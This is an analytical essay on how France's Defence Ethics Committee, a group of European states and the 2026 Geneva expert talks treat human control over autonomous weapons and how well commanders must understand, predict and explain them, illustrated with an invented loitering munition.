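# France's Defence Ethics Committee and European proposals on human control and understanding of autonomous weapons

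## Why a commander's understanding of a weapon matters

In the United Nations talks in Geneva, a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is roughly a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. Armed forces automated parts of this sequence long ago. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Cottier, 2023), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, said that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that select and engage targets while a person watches and can stop them. Incoming fire leaves no time for a person to decide on each shot. The software has since changed. Some newer weapons recognise targets with programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rules, and the engineers often cannot say how the program arrived at a particular result. This raises the practical question of what a person must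 know about a weapon before leaving it to select and engage targets.

At the request of the armed forces minister, France's Defence Ethics Committee delivered its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* on 29 April 2021 as non-binding advice. By January 2023, France, Germany and other European states had proposed a two-tier approach (prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate the rest) to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Such a proposal has no legal force until the parties to the convention adopt it. The Netherlands began a separate process in The Hague in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose declarations are voluntary.

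### What the law asks people to foresee

All three approaches start from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rules that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

The rule of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its user cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Nobody can judge whether using a weapon would break this rule without some idea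 of where its force will land. Identifying military objectives is also harder for software than it looks, because under Article 52 an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working tank usually qualifies, but a burnt-out one may not, and Article 41 protects a crew that has clearly surrendered. From the air, a burnt-out tank or one whose crew has surrendered may look like any other tank.

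The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Commanders must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on what the commander could expect when deciding, not on the outcome. A commander with no basis for predicting the harm or the advantage cannot make the comparison the rule requires.

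Article 57 places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, which means comparing what each available weapon would probably do. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Cottier concludes that users can adjust or nullify an autonomous weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react.

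The word "feasible" leaves some room for interpretation. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that it takes the word to refer to the circumstances, information and means available at the time (the declaration is reproduced in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). An opaque weapon gives a commander less information, but in most cases this does not seem to reduce the commander's duty, because the choice of weapon is itself one of the precautions, and a commander who passed over a better-understood weapon chose to have less information.

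None of these articles mentions predictability, and some delegations in Geneva have argued that it therefore lies outside existing law. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security answered them at the GGE session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the speaker conceded that predictability is not a separate legal requirement but called it an implicit operational necessity, because precautions and proportionality "presume the ability to foresee the effects of attacks". The speaker's reading of the articles seems the better one.

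A more radical objection is that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a good enough machine might one day do so. Cottier partly agrees. He thinks a well-designed system could comply with distinction, but that proportionality requires human judgement because it involves weighing values in a particular situation. Even if the objection succeeded, a commander would still have to know that the machine performs the analysis well in the place where they are about to send it.

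Some of that knowledge should exist before the weapon reaches a unit. Article 36 obliges every state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States can use the ICRC's 2006 guide to conduct these reviews, which is available in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use and need not imagine every possible misuse. They examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether its user can confine the foreseeable effects to the target or control them in time and space. They may approve a weapon on conditions, which then belong in the rules of engagement. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review instead of relying solely on the manufacturer's assurances. A weapon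 needs another review if a modification alters its function or if new evidence emerges about its performance, so software that engineers retrain every few months could need a great many reviews.

The ICRC notes that some states outside the Protocol also review their weapons, while Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations meeting that some states party to it have no procedure for doing so. A sound review leaves the commander less to assess. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set by the review or the instructions for use. But a reviewer cannot know which village will be in the weapon's area of operation on a given day, so the commander still has to make that part of the forecast.

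### Five terms and an invented munition

Diplomats and engineers do not always mean the same things by the adjectives they use to describe what a commander should know about a weapon. *Mystery Machines* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found "significant ambiguity" about what makes an intelligent system predictable or understandable. In 2026 the British delegate told the United Nations meeting that the terms predictable, explainable and traceable have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use them widely.

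An invented example, with made-up figures, helps to distinguish the terms. A crew launches a munition over an area four kilometres square, where it circles for up to 30 minutes and photographs the ground. An image classifier, a program trained on thousands of labelled photographs, scores how closely each object resembles an armoured vehicle. The munition dives on the first object whose score passes a threshold. If no object passes within the 30 minutes, it lands and disarms.

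| Term | Meaning | In the case of the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Users can grasp the system's workings, limits and likely effects well enough to judge whether to use it | The commander knows what terrain and weather the training photographs covered, and that the classifier cannot recognise a surrender |
| Explainable | A person can obtain intelligible reasons for a particular output | An analyst can say why this object scored as a tank |
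| Predictable | People can foresee the system's behaviour and effects in given circumstances | The commander can foresee roughly what the munition will hit in this valley today |
| Reliable | The system performs as intended consistently | Flight after flight, it strikes armoured vehicles and leaves other objects alone |
| Traceable | Investigators can reconstruct the system's data, design history and decisions afterwards | Records show the image, the score and the software version behind a strike |

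Suppose that in trials the classifier recognises 98 of every 100 armoured vehicles and wrongly marks 2 of every 100 other vehicles as armoured. Over a front-line area with 10 armoured vehicles and 5 abandoned cars, an average of 9.8 armoured vehicles and 0.1 cars would pass the threshold, so about one strike in a hundred would hit a car. Over a town with 10 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones, the averages would be 9.8 and 10, so about half the strikes would hit a civilian vehicle, even though the classifier's error rates are the same. A commander who knows only the trial results cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate, because that also depends on who else is in the area and who may drive into it during the half-hour.

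Even that calculation assumes that the trial score holds outside the trials, which is hard to judge without an explanation of how the weapon identifies targets. Suppose the classifier is a deep neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that no person can read as reasons. Suppose also that most of the tanks in its training photographs stood on churned mud, and the network has learned to respond to the mud. It does very well on a muddy test range, but over ploughed fields the weapon may dive on a tractor. Boothby is concerned that systems reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons may later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

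The mud example is hypothetical, but this type of failure is a known concern. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassification of targets under unfamiliar conditions among the dangers of AI-powered weapons. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) attributes unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law, to the quality, availability and biases of data. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers also warned about training data that does not match the situation on the ground, in their foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a commission launched at the 2023 summit.

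The network could be replaced with a short decision tree, also learned from examples, that marks as a tank anything more than six metres long with tracks and a hot engine. Anyone could read off the reason for each output. But the tree would also mark bulldozers and some harvesters, and it would miss every tank that had stood long enough to cool. The explanation would not make the weapon more reliable, but it would make these errors easy to foresee, and a sensible commander would keep the weapon away from farmland at harvest time.

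Engineers can try to get a comparable explanation out of the neural network, with mixed success. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes one technique in which engineers train a simple, readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque model's outputs, and then read the surrogate. Because the surrogate is only an approximation, it might attribute the munition's output to tracks and a gun barrel when the network was responding to mud. A commander who believed that explanation would be worse off than one who knew that no explanation existed. Marijan reports that some scholars say such methods offer an "ersatz understanding".

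Commentators disagree about how far the law should require autonomous weapons to be explainable. The campaign group Article 36 argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* for a legal requirement that would prohibit some kinds of system outright. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) treat a lack of transparency as a possible violation of the law of armed conflict in itself. Boothby doubts that states, especially those fighting for survival, will accept a general ban on unexplained systems. He expects them to set thresholds of trustworthiness that rise with the consequences of an error. He adds that humans also make errors, but that theirs are easier to identify and learn from.

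Under the existing rules, predictability matters most, because distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on a weapon's effects. Reliability in tests is evidence for predicting those effects, but the evidence weakens as battlefield conditions diverge from test conditions. An explanation of the weapon's behaviour can show how far the test results apply elsewhere. Traceability is most useful after a strike, when someone has to find out what happened. The British delegate told the United Nations meeting that traceability concerns reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, and is generally not about tracing a weapon back to an accountable person.

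### How states decide in Geneva

States argue over these words in the CCW, whose five protocols restrict particular weapons, from landmines to blinding lasers. The latest protocol dates from 2003. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons and held them in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up the GGE, which has met since 2017. The Group is open to every party, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations can take part. It prepares texts and recommendations, but the parties make the decisions.

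According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the convention has 128 parties. All of them must agree before it can adopt anything, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). One state can therefore hold up the rest, and the Group's meetings have often produced little. The round that began in 2020 ended in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report. The chair instead published a summary listing the options under discussion: a binding treaty, a political declaration, a compilation of existing law and good practice, or no new measures. In 2023, the parties avoided that disagreement by adopting a mandate for the Group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

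The Group's best-known agreed text is a list of 11 non-binding guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under one, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapon systems. Another, Guiding Principle E, concerns the legal review of new weapons, and the United Kingdom was still citing it at the United Nations meeting in 2026. Neither specifies how much the responsible human has to understand. The French Committee had the principles available when it took up that question, and reprinted all 11 as an appendix to its opinion.

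## The French Committee's line between full and partial autonomy

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, set up the Defence Ethics Committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it the same day for an opinion on autonomous lethal weapons. Most of the 18 members she appointed came from state service. Bernard Pêcheur, a former section president at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chaired the committee. The other members included a former chief of the defence staff, a former chief of the army staff, serving officers and procurement officials, an engineer who had written on robot autonomy, a neurologist, a historian and the president of a bank. The membership list that the French Ministry of Defence published with the opinion includes nobody from a humanitarian organisation or from the campaign to ban autonomous lethal weapons.

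The Committee excluded from its study the gendarmerie, remotely piloted weapons and decision-support systems (software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself apply force). It included cyber weapons that can kill, for instance through an attack on a power plant. It accepted that decision-support systems raise ethical questions, but saw no benefit in studying them together with weapons. This broad exclusion covers even software that finds a vehicle, labels it hostile and shows it to a soldier who fires two seconds later, however little the soldier contributed to the decision.

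### Two definitions and their neighbours

The Committee considers a weapon a LAWS only if its makers have programmed it to be able to change its own rules of operation "beyond a determined framework of use". The weapon must also be able to compute decisions and act on them without human command assessing the situation. The framework of use is the target, area, time limits, constraints and rules of engagement that command sets for a mission.

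A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) is one to which command can assign critical functions after assessing the situation, within limits of time and space and under conditions. These functions are the steps that lead to the use of force, and they include engagement, so a PALWS may fire without a further human decision. It must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report. The original French text, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), calls these systems SALIA, for lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy", with no word for "partially". The Committee treats naval mines and proximity fuzes as merely automated, because one sensor triggers one reaction.

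The invented munition that circles in search of armoured vehicles is roughly a LAWS in the Geneva sense, since nobody intervenes between launch and impact. In the Committee's sense it is a PALWS, given suitable safeguards, because command set the area, the time and the type of target, and the software cannot change them. Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the Committee and directed the ministry's strategic research institute, suggests in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that two real munitions that loiter before striking, Israel's Harop and Turkey's Kargu-2, could also count as PALWS.

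French policy already defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) narrowly. In Geneva in August 2019, France had described them as systems able to define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation, and to use lethal force "without any form of human control or oversight". The Committee kept the idea of a weapon that acts outside its framework, but dropped the requirement that all control be absent. It also noted that some experts consider self-reprogramming a contradiction in terms, since a human would have had to program the ability.

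*Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), written by two members of the National Assembly, had started from what looks like a wider definition: weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. It then narrowed this definition with a six-level scale of automation, counting only level 5 weapons as LAWS. At level 4, the weapon fires on targets it has selected, but a supervisor can deactivate it. At level 5, nobody can regain control of the weapon except by destroying it.

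Their test and the Committee's can give different answers. Suppose the crew launches the munition with its radio link switched off to avoid enemy detection. Nobody can recall it, which points to level 5, but it cannot change its rules, so the Committee could class it as a PALWS. The armed forces' doctrine centre, whose definitions the Committee appended to its opinion, allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to break contact deliberately in this way. According to the same appendix, the ICRC regards some semi-autonomous weapons as autonomous, and the difference matters for weapons already in service.

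### Why the Committee refuses LAWS and accepts PALWS

The Committee gives four reasons for refusing LAWS in its sense:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would contradict a principle drawn from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the French Constitution, under which the political authorities must be free to decide how to use the armed forces.
- They would offer no assurance of compliance with IHL.
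- They would offend military ethics, which the Committee describes as honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity, and might provoke an identity crisis in the ranks.

It wants France to refuse to use, manufacture or export such weapons, but to continue research, partly to defend against other people's.

The command and constitutional reasons follow almost directly from the definition, because a weapon that can leave the framework its commanders set is already outside their control. The IHL reason depends instead on what software can do. The Committee illustrates it with an armed person who has an adult's build and a child's features, a case that even soldiers do not always resolve the same way. But a PALWS assigned to engage people in a town could encounter the same person. The Committee relies on the framework of use and on legal review to keep the weapon out of situations it cannot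 handle. According to *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*, an essay by the naval analyst Pelliard for the French institute FMES, Jeangène Vilmer proposes firmer rules in his own work. He recommends avoiding the use of autonomous weapons in cities and aiming them only at objects. Neither rule is among the Committee's 25 guidelines.

The Committee's case for PALWS is largely that defenders may have too little time to respond unaided to missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound, or to a swarm of small armed drones. Machines can also clear routes of explosives, watch an area for longer than a crew could, and take more factors into account when estimating collateral damage. The Committee also argues that less cautious countries could overtake France. But it sets five conditions for PALWS, the "5 Cs".

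| Condition | What the Committee asks for |
|---|---|
| Command | Command sets a framework of use for every mission, and only the chain of command may change targets or cancel the mission |
| Risk control | The forces validate autonomous functions before the weapon enters service and throughout its life, and share lessons from operations |
| Compliance | Reviewers carry out a complete legal review whenever engineers develop decision-making autonomy in a lethal weapon |
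| Competence | Everyone from operators to strategic leaders trains on the weapon's uses and limits |
| Confidence | Engineers test and approve critical functions, and France keeps control of the hardware and software |

The Committee insists that the line between LAWS and PALWS must rest on technical and organisational safeguards, such as certification or emergency deactivation, as well as on the user's good intentions.

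### How much a commander must understand

None of the guidelines specifies how well a commander must understand a PALWS. The Committee addresses this in scattered paragraphs, and its demands vary in strength.

The Committee acknowledges that the correlations a learning algorithm finds are mostly "meaningless to a human being", so its results can be hard to explain. It concludes that people could mistrust a system that picks targets without giving intelligible reasons, but does not call for a ban on such targeting. It asks for extensive testing of AI functions that have a strong impact and little supervision, and says that "interpretability" and "auditability" must be taken into account. A procurement official could take interpretability into account and still buy an opaque classifier with an excellent test record.

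The Committee is firmer about prediction. It describes human control as supervising high-level goals rather than watching each action. Soldiers must therefore have the information they need to follow the mission, predict the states the system is heading for and take over when necessary. For the circling munition, they would need to know where it is, how long it has left and what kinds of object could set it off, but not necessarily why a particular object was classified as a tank.

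Learning during a mission makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, and the Committee is not entirely consistent about this. It gives keeping machine learning off-line as an example of good practice, because engineers then retain control over the data and over changes to the system. Yet in the accompanying guideline it asks only for clear conditions under which a weapon may keep learning during a mission. The Committee also accepts that a PALWS may carry software that changes its own rules, or another PALWS's rules, during a mission. This is compatible with the Committee's definitions only if the changes stay within the framework of use. Jeangène Vilmer describes a stricter limit, under which a PALWS cannot change its own rules at all.

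The Committee warns that uncontrolled learning could produce behaviour outside the framework. A learning weapon can therefore be classified as a PALWS only if engineers can already predict the limits of what it might learn. This makes predictability nearly a condition for using any PALWS, while explainability is one of several safeguards.

The evidence given to de Ganay and Gouttefarde suggests why the Committee may have stopped there. The philosopher Dominique Lambert considered explainability indispensable for soldiers and society to trust such weapons. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the Defence Innovation Agency, told the deputies that nobody could explain the whole process inside a large neural network. The procurement agency had drafted a guide that starts from an acceptable level of risk. The Committee's final position was closer to those of Chiva and the procurement agency than to Lambert's.

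Information does not help users much if they stop questioning the machine. The Committee uses the term "legitimization risk" for what other writers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Automation disrupts the habits soldiers use to catch errors, and they may come to trust the system blindly or doubt their own ability to take over. Too much information can mislead them as badly as too little. The Committee's remedies are training and a rule against treating the human as a last resort when the automated functions fail.

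### If a ship's gun destroys the wrong aircraft

The Committee's most concrete case is Phalanx, a gun system on US Navy ships. Once in service, it can detect, classify and engage incoming threats without human intervention. The Committee asks who would be responsible if such a system destroyed a non-hostile aircraft, and lists what investigators would need to know: who decided to use the system in that environment, whether they knew of the potential error, whether the deployment followed doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risk. It rules out blaming the weapon, which it calls "a thing", but does not say who would be responsible in this particular case. It asks the forces to set out everyone's responsibilities in advance, without trying to predict what a court would decide.

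According to the legal texts that the Committee appended, a crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. A captain who switched the gun to automatic against missiles, unaware of any civilian aircraft nearby, would probably have neither. French criminal law can also apply to some forms of negligence. This includes negligence by people who only helped to create the dangerous situation, if they exposed others to a particularly serious risk that they must have been aware of.

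Suppose the gun tends to mistake a descending helicopter for a missile. If the manual warned of this and the captain left the gun on automatic beside a helicopter route, suspicion would fall on the captain. If the testers found the fault but left it out of the manual, suspicion would shift towards them and their superiors. If nobody had tested for the fault, there might be no individual to convict, although commanders would still have to account to the government for the engagement. Blame depends largely on what each person understood about the gun, which is a practical reason to write down its known failures.

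Jeangène Vilmer accepts that autonomy makes responsibility harder, but not impossible, to establish. He cites the jurist Marco Sassòli's view that autonomous decision-making does not "break the causal chain", and compares the problem to a plane crash on autopilot. Human control can also fail. Pelliard recalls that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus in 1988 after a radar operator misread its movements, and thinks AI could now warn an operator of such a mistake.

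It is unclear which category Phalanx belongs to. The Committee discusses it among the risks of PALWS, whereas de Ganay and Gouttefarde class it as automated because it always responds in the same way to a known threat. The classification would determine whether the safeguards for PALWS apply to Phalanx, but destroying an aircraft would kill the people on board under either classification.

### Three objections

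France gives up little by renouncing fully autonomous weapons. De Ganay and Gouttefarde concluded that such weapons did not exist and were of no operational interest to armed forces. Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing deputy on their inquiry, warned in an annex that the narrow definition should not hide serious misuse of the wider class of weapons, and called for specific, internationally recognised red lines. Jeangène Vilmer considers it a legitimate concern that France may have banned "something nobody ever wanted" and so legitimised the more realistic category. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) is acceptable only if it meets the conditions.

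The Committee thought that others, including terrorist groups, could build LAWS as it defined them in the medium term. Pelliard now finds it hard to maintain that no such systems exist, though he is using the deputies' wider wording. The ban therefore has some purpose for the future. Still, if the Committee was right that no such weapon existed, the renunciation removed nothing from the French arsenal. The Committee's conditions for PALWS are only advice. EGE's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, from a French school of economic warfare, recommends making the distinction between LAWS and PALWS clearer, because hostile actors can portray the ambiguity as double talk.

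Paragraph 55 of the 2021 opinion is harder to defend because, read alone, it seems to permit the weapon the Committee has just rejected. The Committee explains that a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can go beyond its specifications, then adds that overriding them might exceptionally bring an operational advantage and be "an acceptable option to military command in certain circumstances". But under the guidelines, a partially autonomous system (PALWS) must never be able to leave its framework unless the chain of command intervenes, and in an emergency command must explicitly validate a new framework. On that reading, paragraph 55 allows an exception only when the commander authorises it.

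This is probably what the Committee meant, but it weakens the claim that LAWS and PALWS differ in nature. If engineers build a weapon that can exceed its specifications once a commander approves, the only difference from a LAWS may be a software lock. That lock would have to withstand faults, hacking and pressure from headquarters to act quickly.

Approval in an emergency also takes time, which commanders may not have. The German anti-militarist group Informationsstelle Militarisierung complained in *Frankreich* (June 2021) that the French would let machines do almost everything so long as a human took the final decision, and that the speed and volume of material would prevent anyone from taking that decision competently. This somewhat misdescribes the proposal, because the Committee does not require a human decision before each shot. Command makes the important judgement earlier, when it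 assigns the task and sets its limits.

That is a reasonable reply for a ship's gun on the open sea, but a weaker one for a munition over a town, where civilians may arrive after launch. The less a person can do during the mission, the more the commander must foresee beforehand. Pelliard proposes that at least two of three controls should be present: limits on the mission, justified trust in the system, and a human veto. Jamming or deep water can remove the veto. The commander must then rely more on trust in the system, which may not be justified in a new location. Pelliard points out that a system trained to spot threatening boats around Toulon would not suit Abu Dhabi, which has a different coastline and traditional craft.

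### The government's response and the 2025 opinion

The opinion mostly confirmed what the government already thought, as the trade publication ActuIA observed at the time. In May 2021 Parly declared that "France says and will always say no to killer robots". The Committee's own influence shows most clearly in France's diplomatic vocabulary. In a submission to the United Nations, France (2024) contrasted "fully" autonomous weapons with "partially" autonomous ones "to which the military command can assign the computation" of tasks. This description of partially autonomous weapons is nearly word for word the Committee's definition of a PALWS.

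In January 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee turned to military AI in general, including the decision-support systems it had previously left aside. Its *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* contains nine principles and 12 recommendations. One of the opinion's examples is DeMAIA, a system for the crews of Griffon armoured vehicles, who struggle to follow images from six cameras. The software detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away and draws a red rectangle around them. It influences where the crew looks and perhaps whom they shoot, although it does not fire weapons itself.

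The Committee now asks for more on explainability. Under transparency, it wants designers, military authorities and end users to have the information they need to understand "how and why a specific result was obtained". They should receive documents on the system's purpose, methods, training data and test data. These would help a Griffon crew learn when DeMAIA tends to fail, but because they are written before the mission, they cannot explain why a rectangle has just appeared around a particular hedge. The Committee seems aware of this limit, since it wants soldiers to understand the documents but considers it more important that they can recognise when an AI function has become degraded, compromised or insufficient.

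Responsibility stays with humans, as in 2021, but the list of those responsible now also includes manufacturers, programmers and the annotators who label training data. If a network learned to recognise mud instead of tanks, investigators could ask who chose and labelled the training photographs as well as who launched the weapon.

For decision support, the Committee holds that humans must evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them. A commander may reject the system's result based on experience or intuition, and others must treat such doubts as legitimate. The Committee also wants tools robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a commander is overloaded, but such a commander is poorly placed to doubt the machine. The Committee says a doubtful commander should check "whenever possible", but checking may not be possible during a saturation attack.

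## The Franco-German proposals and the Geneva text of 2026

When the French Committee reported, France had been working with Germany on a common position for more than three years. At the GGE's first session, in November 2017, the two governments submitted a joint working paper proposing a middle course between a treaty banning autonomous weapons and no new measures. Their proposals would not have required states to give up any weapons. States would affirm in a political declaration that humans should take the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. A code of conduct, politically but not legally binding, could follow, and a committee of technical experts would keep diplomats informed about new developments.

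In 2021 France and Germany moved to the two-tier approach. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in a fuller version in July 2022, which asked states to do two things:

- outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapon systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command;
- regulate other lethal weapon systems with autonomous features so that they comply with IHL, by preserving human responsibility and accountability, ensuring appropriate human control and taking measures to reduce risk.

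The first tier is close to what the French Committee calls a LAWS, so it is open to the same complaint that governments are renouncing a weapon none of them wants. The second tier would have far more practical effect because it would cover both the circling munition and the ship's gun.

The seven governments were also more specific than the Committee about what people must know. They wanted enough assurance that an activated weapon would behave foreseeably for its users to judge whether its actions would comply with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intentions. Developers, commanders and operators, each according to their role, therefore needed a sufficient understanding of

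- how the weapon operates,
- what effects it has, and
- how it is likely to interact with its environment.

With that knowledge, commanders and operators should be able to predict the weapon's behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. They would also set the mission's target types and its limits in space and time, similar to those in the Committee's framework of use, and approve any substantial change.

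Requiring an explanation after a strike is a fairly modest demand. If the munition hits a tractor and an analyst shows a week later that the classifier had reacted to mud, the next commander benefits, but the first one launched without knowing it could do so. Still, the 2022 paper gave particular people the duty to understand the weapon, and the Geneva text later became vaguer about who must understand it.

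### Three years of drafting under a Dutch chair

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states commented on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a first version from November 2024 and several more from 2025. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". States could therefore reopen any sentence until the last evening of the talks, which some of them did.

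The draft described a LAWS in the usual Geneva sense, as a combination of weapons and technological components that works as one system. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the final session, In den Bosch read out how the Group understood this wording. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, whether a system counts as a LAWS depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its main function. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have selected, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the system chooses, in which case it remains a LAWS.

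The hypothetical munition therefore counts as LAWS in the Geneva sense, because its crew chooses only a category (armoured vehicles) and the software picks the object. It might not count if the crew assigned it a column of tanks they had already identified. A ship's gun with a fully automatic mode would probably count even if its crew seldom switched that mode on. Because the French Committee uses the term more narrowly, France can refuse LAWS in the Committee's sense and still support regulating LAWS in the Geneva sense.

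### The dispute over paragraph 40(c)

Paragraph 40 of the draft, on reducing risk, opened with the need for people to understand a weapon's expected use and anticipated effects. Subparagraph (c) called for predictability and reliability in one sentence, and for explainability and traceability in the next. When delegates debated it on 2 September, they disagreed about how much it should require, but few speakers wanted to delete it.

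Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep both explainability and traceability. Mexico's delegate argued that meaningful human control and accountability depend on the understanding these concepts provide, and Spain's delegate considered both concepts essential to compliance with IHL. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, defended predictability and reliability, arguing that any responsible user or commander would want to know that the weapon has them.

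France wanted the word "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the disputed terms, and Australia, Japan and Singapore supported this. Singapore's delegate pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Some qualifier seems necessary, because wind and worn barrels make even an artillery shell somewhat unpredictable, and a rule that required perfect prediction would prohibit most of what armies fire. But "sufficiently" on its own lets each state decide what is sufficient for its own weapons, and a state might decide that a classifier with a 98 per cent success rate is good enough anywhere.

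Australia's version was better because it tied the qualifier to a purpose. A weapon would have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its functioning and effects within the law. The munition might meet that standard over a front line with few civilian vehicles but fail to meet it over a town full of them.

The United Kingdom also wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". It proposed that the second sentence cover only explainability and specify that the weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs must be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It wanted to drop "traceable" because it considered the term closely related to explainability and likely to cause confusion, though it did not object to the concept.

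The speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security thought that the substance of these terms mattered more than the labels, and that the draft already contained most of it. The speaker also thought that spreading this substance across the text would work better than putting it all in one subparagraph.

| Term | Where Utrecht found its substance in the draft of 2 September |
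|---|---|
| Predictability | Paragraph 32, a prohibition on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate |
| Reliability | Paragraphs on stable performance, testing, and bias in data |
| Explainability | The opening of paragraph 40, and a paragraph on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations |
| Traceability | Barely present, so Utrecht proposed that states keep records such as operational logs |

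This was a sensible precaution in case 40(c) was removed, although the table offers more reassurance about predictability than about explainability. A commander can understand that a classifier fails in snow even if no one can explain why it marked a particular object as a tank. The two paragraphs that Utrecht cited for explainability would require knowledge of such failures, but probably not an explanation of a particular identification.

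### "Can be understood"

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning. It kept the disputed terms, in what was now paragraph 39, and added wording on what they meant in this context. But he had changed the paragraph's opening so that states would no longer have to ensure an understanding of a weapon's use and effects, only that these "can be understood". According to the transcript from the United Nations (2026), he made the change because an understanding is difficult to ensure.

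A defence ministry can test a weapon, write an accurate manual and train its officers, but it cannot guarantee that a commander understands the weapon when using it. A state can fulfil a duty to make understanding possible, and others can check that it has, at least in principle. The drawback is that the duty now applies to the weapon and its documentation. If the manual explains that the munition mistakes tractors for tanks, the state has met this requirement even if the commander never opened the manual. The commander's duties under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I still apply, and the draft also asked for training, but the 2022 European paper had stated directly that commanders and operators must understand the weapon.

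The first reactions were friendly. France's delegate reminded the others that the text was not a treaty and said that France could accept it as it stood. Switzerland and Belgium warned against weakening it further. The United States was satisfied with its overall structure, but wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle. The four adjectives were vulnerable to this demand, because even the United Kingdom, which wanted to keep some of them, saw them as technical terms.

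The Group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after In den Bosch had stopped the clock to gain time. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also omits design and development, and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not say which of them objected to these words. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

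The requirement about understanding survived, although the word "explainable" did not. When In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the November conference, he said its risk measures rest on one condition, that a weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood" in different circumstances, according to the United Nations transcript.

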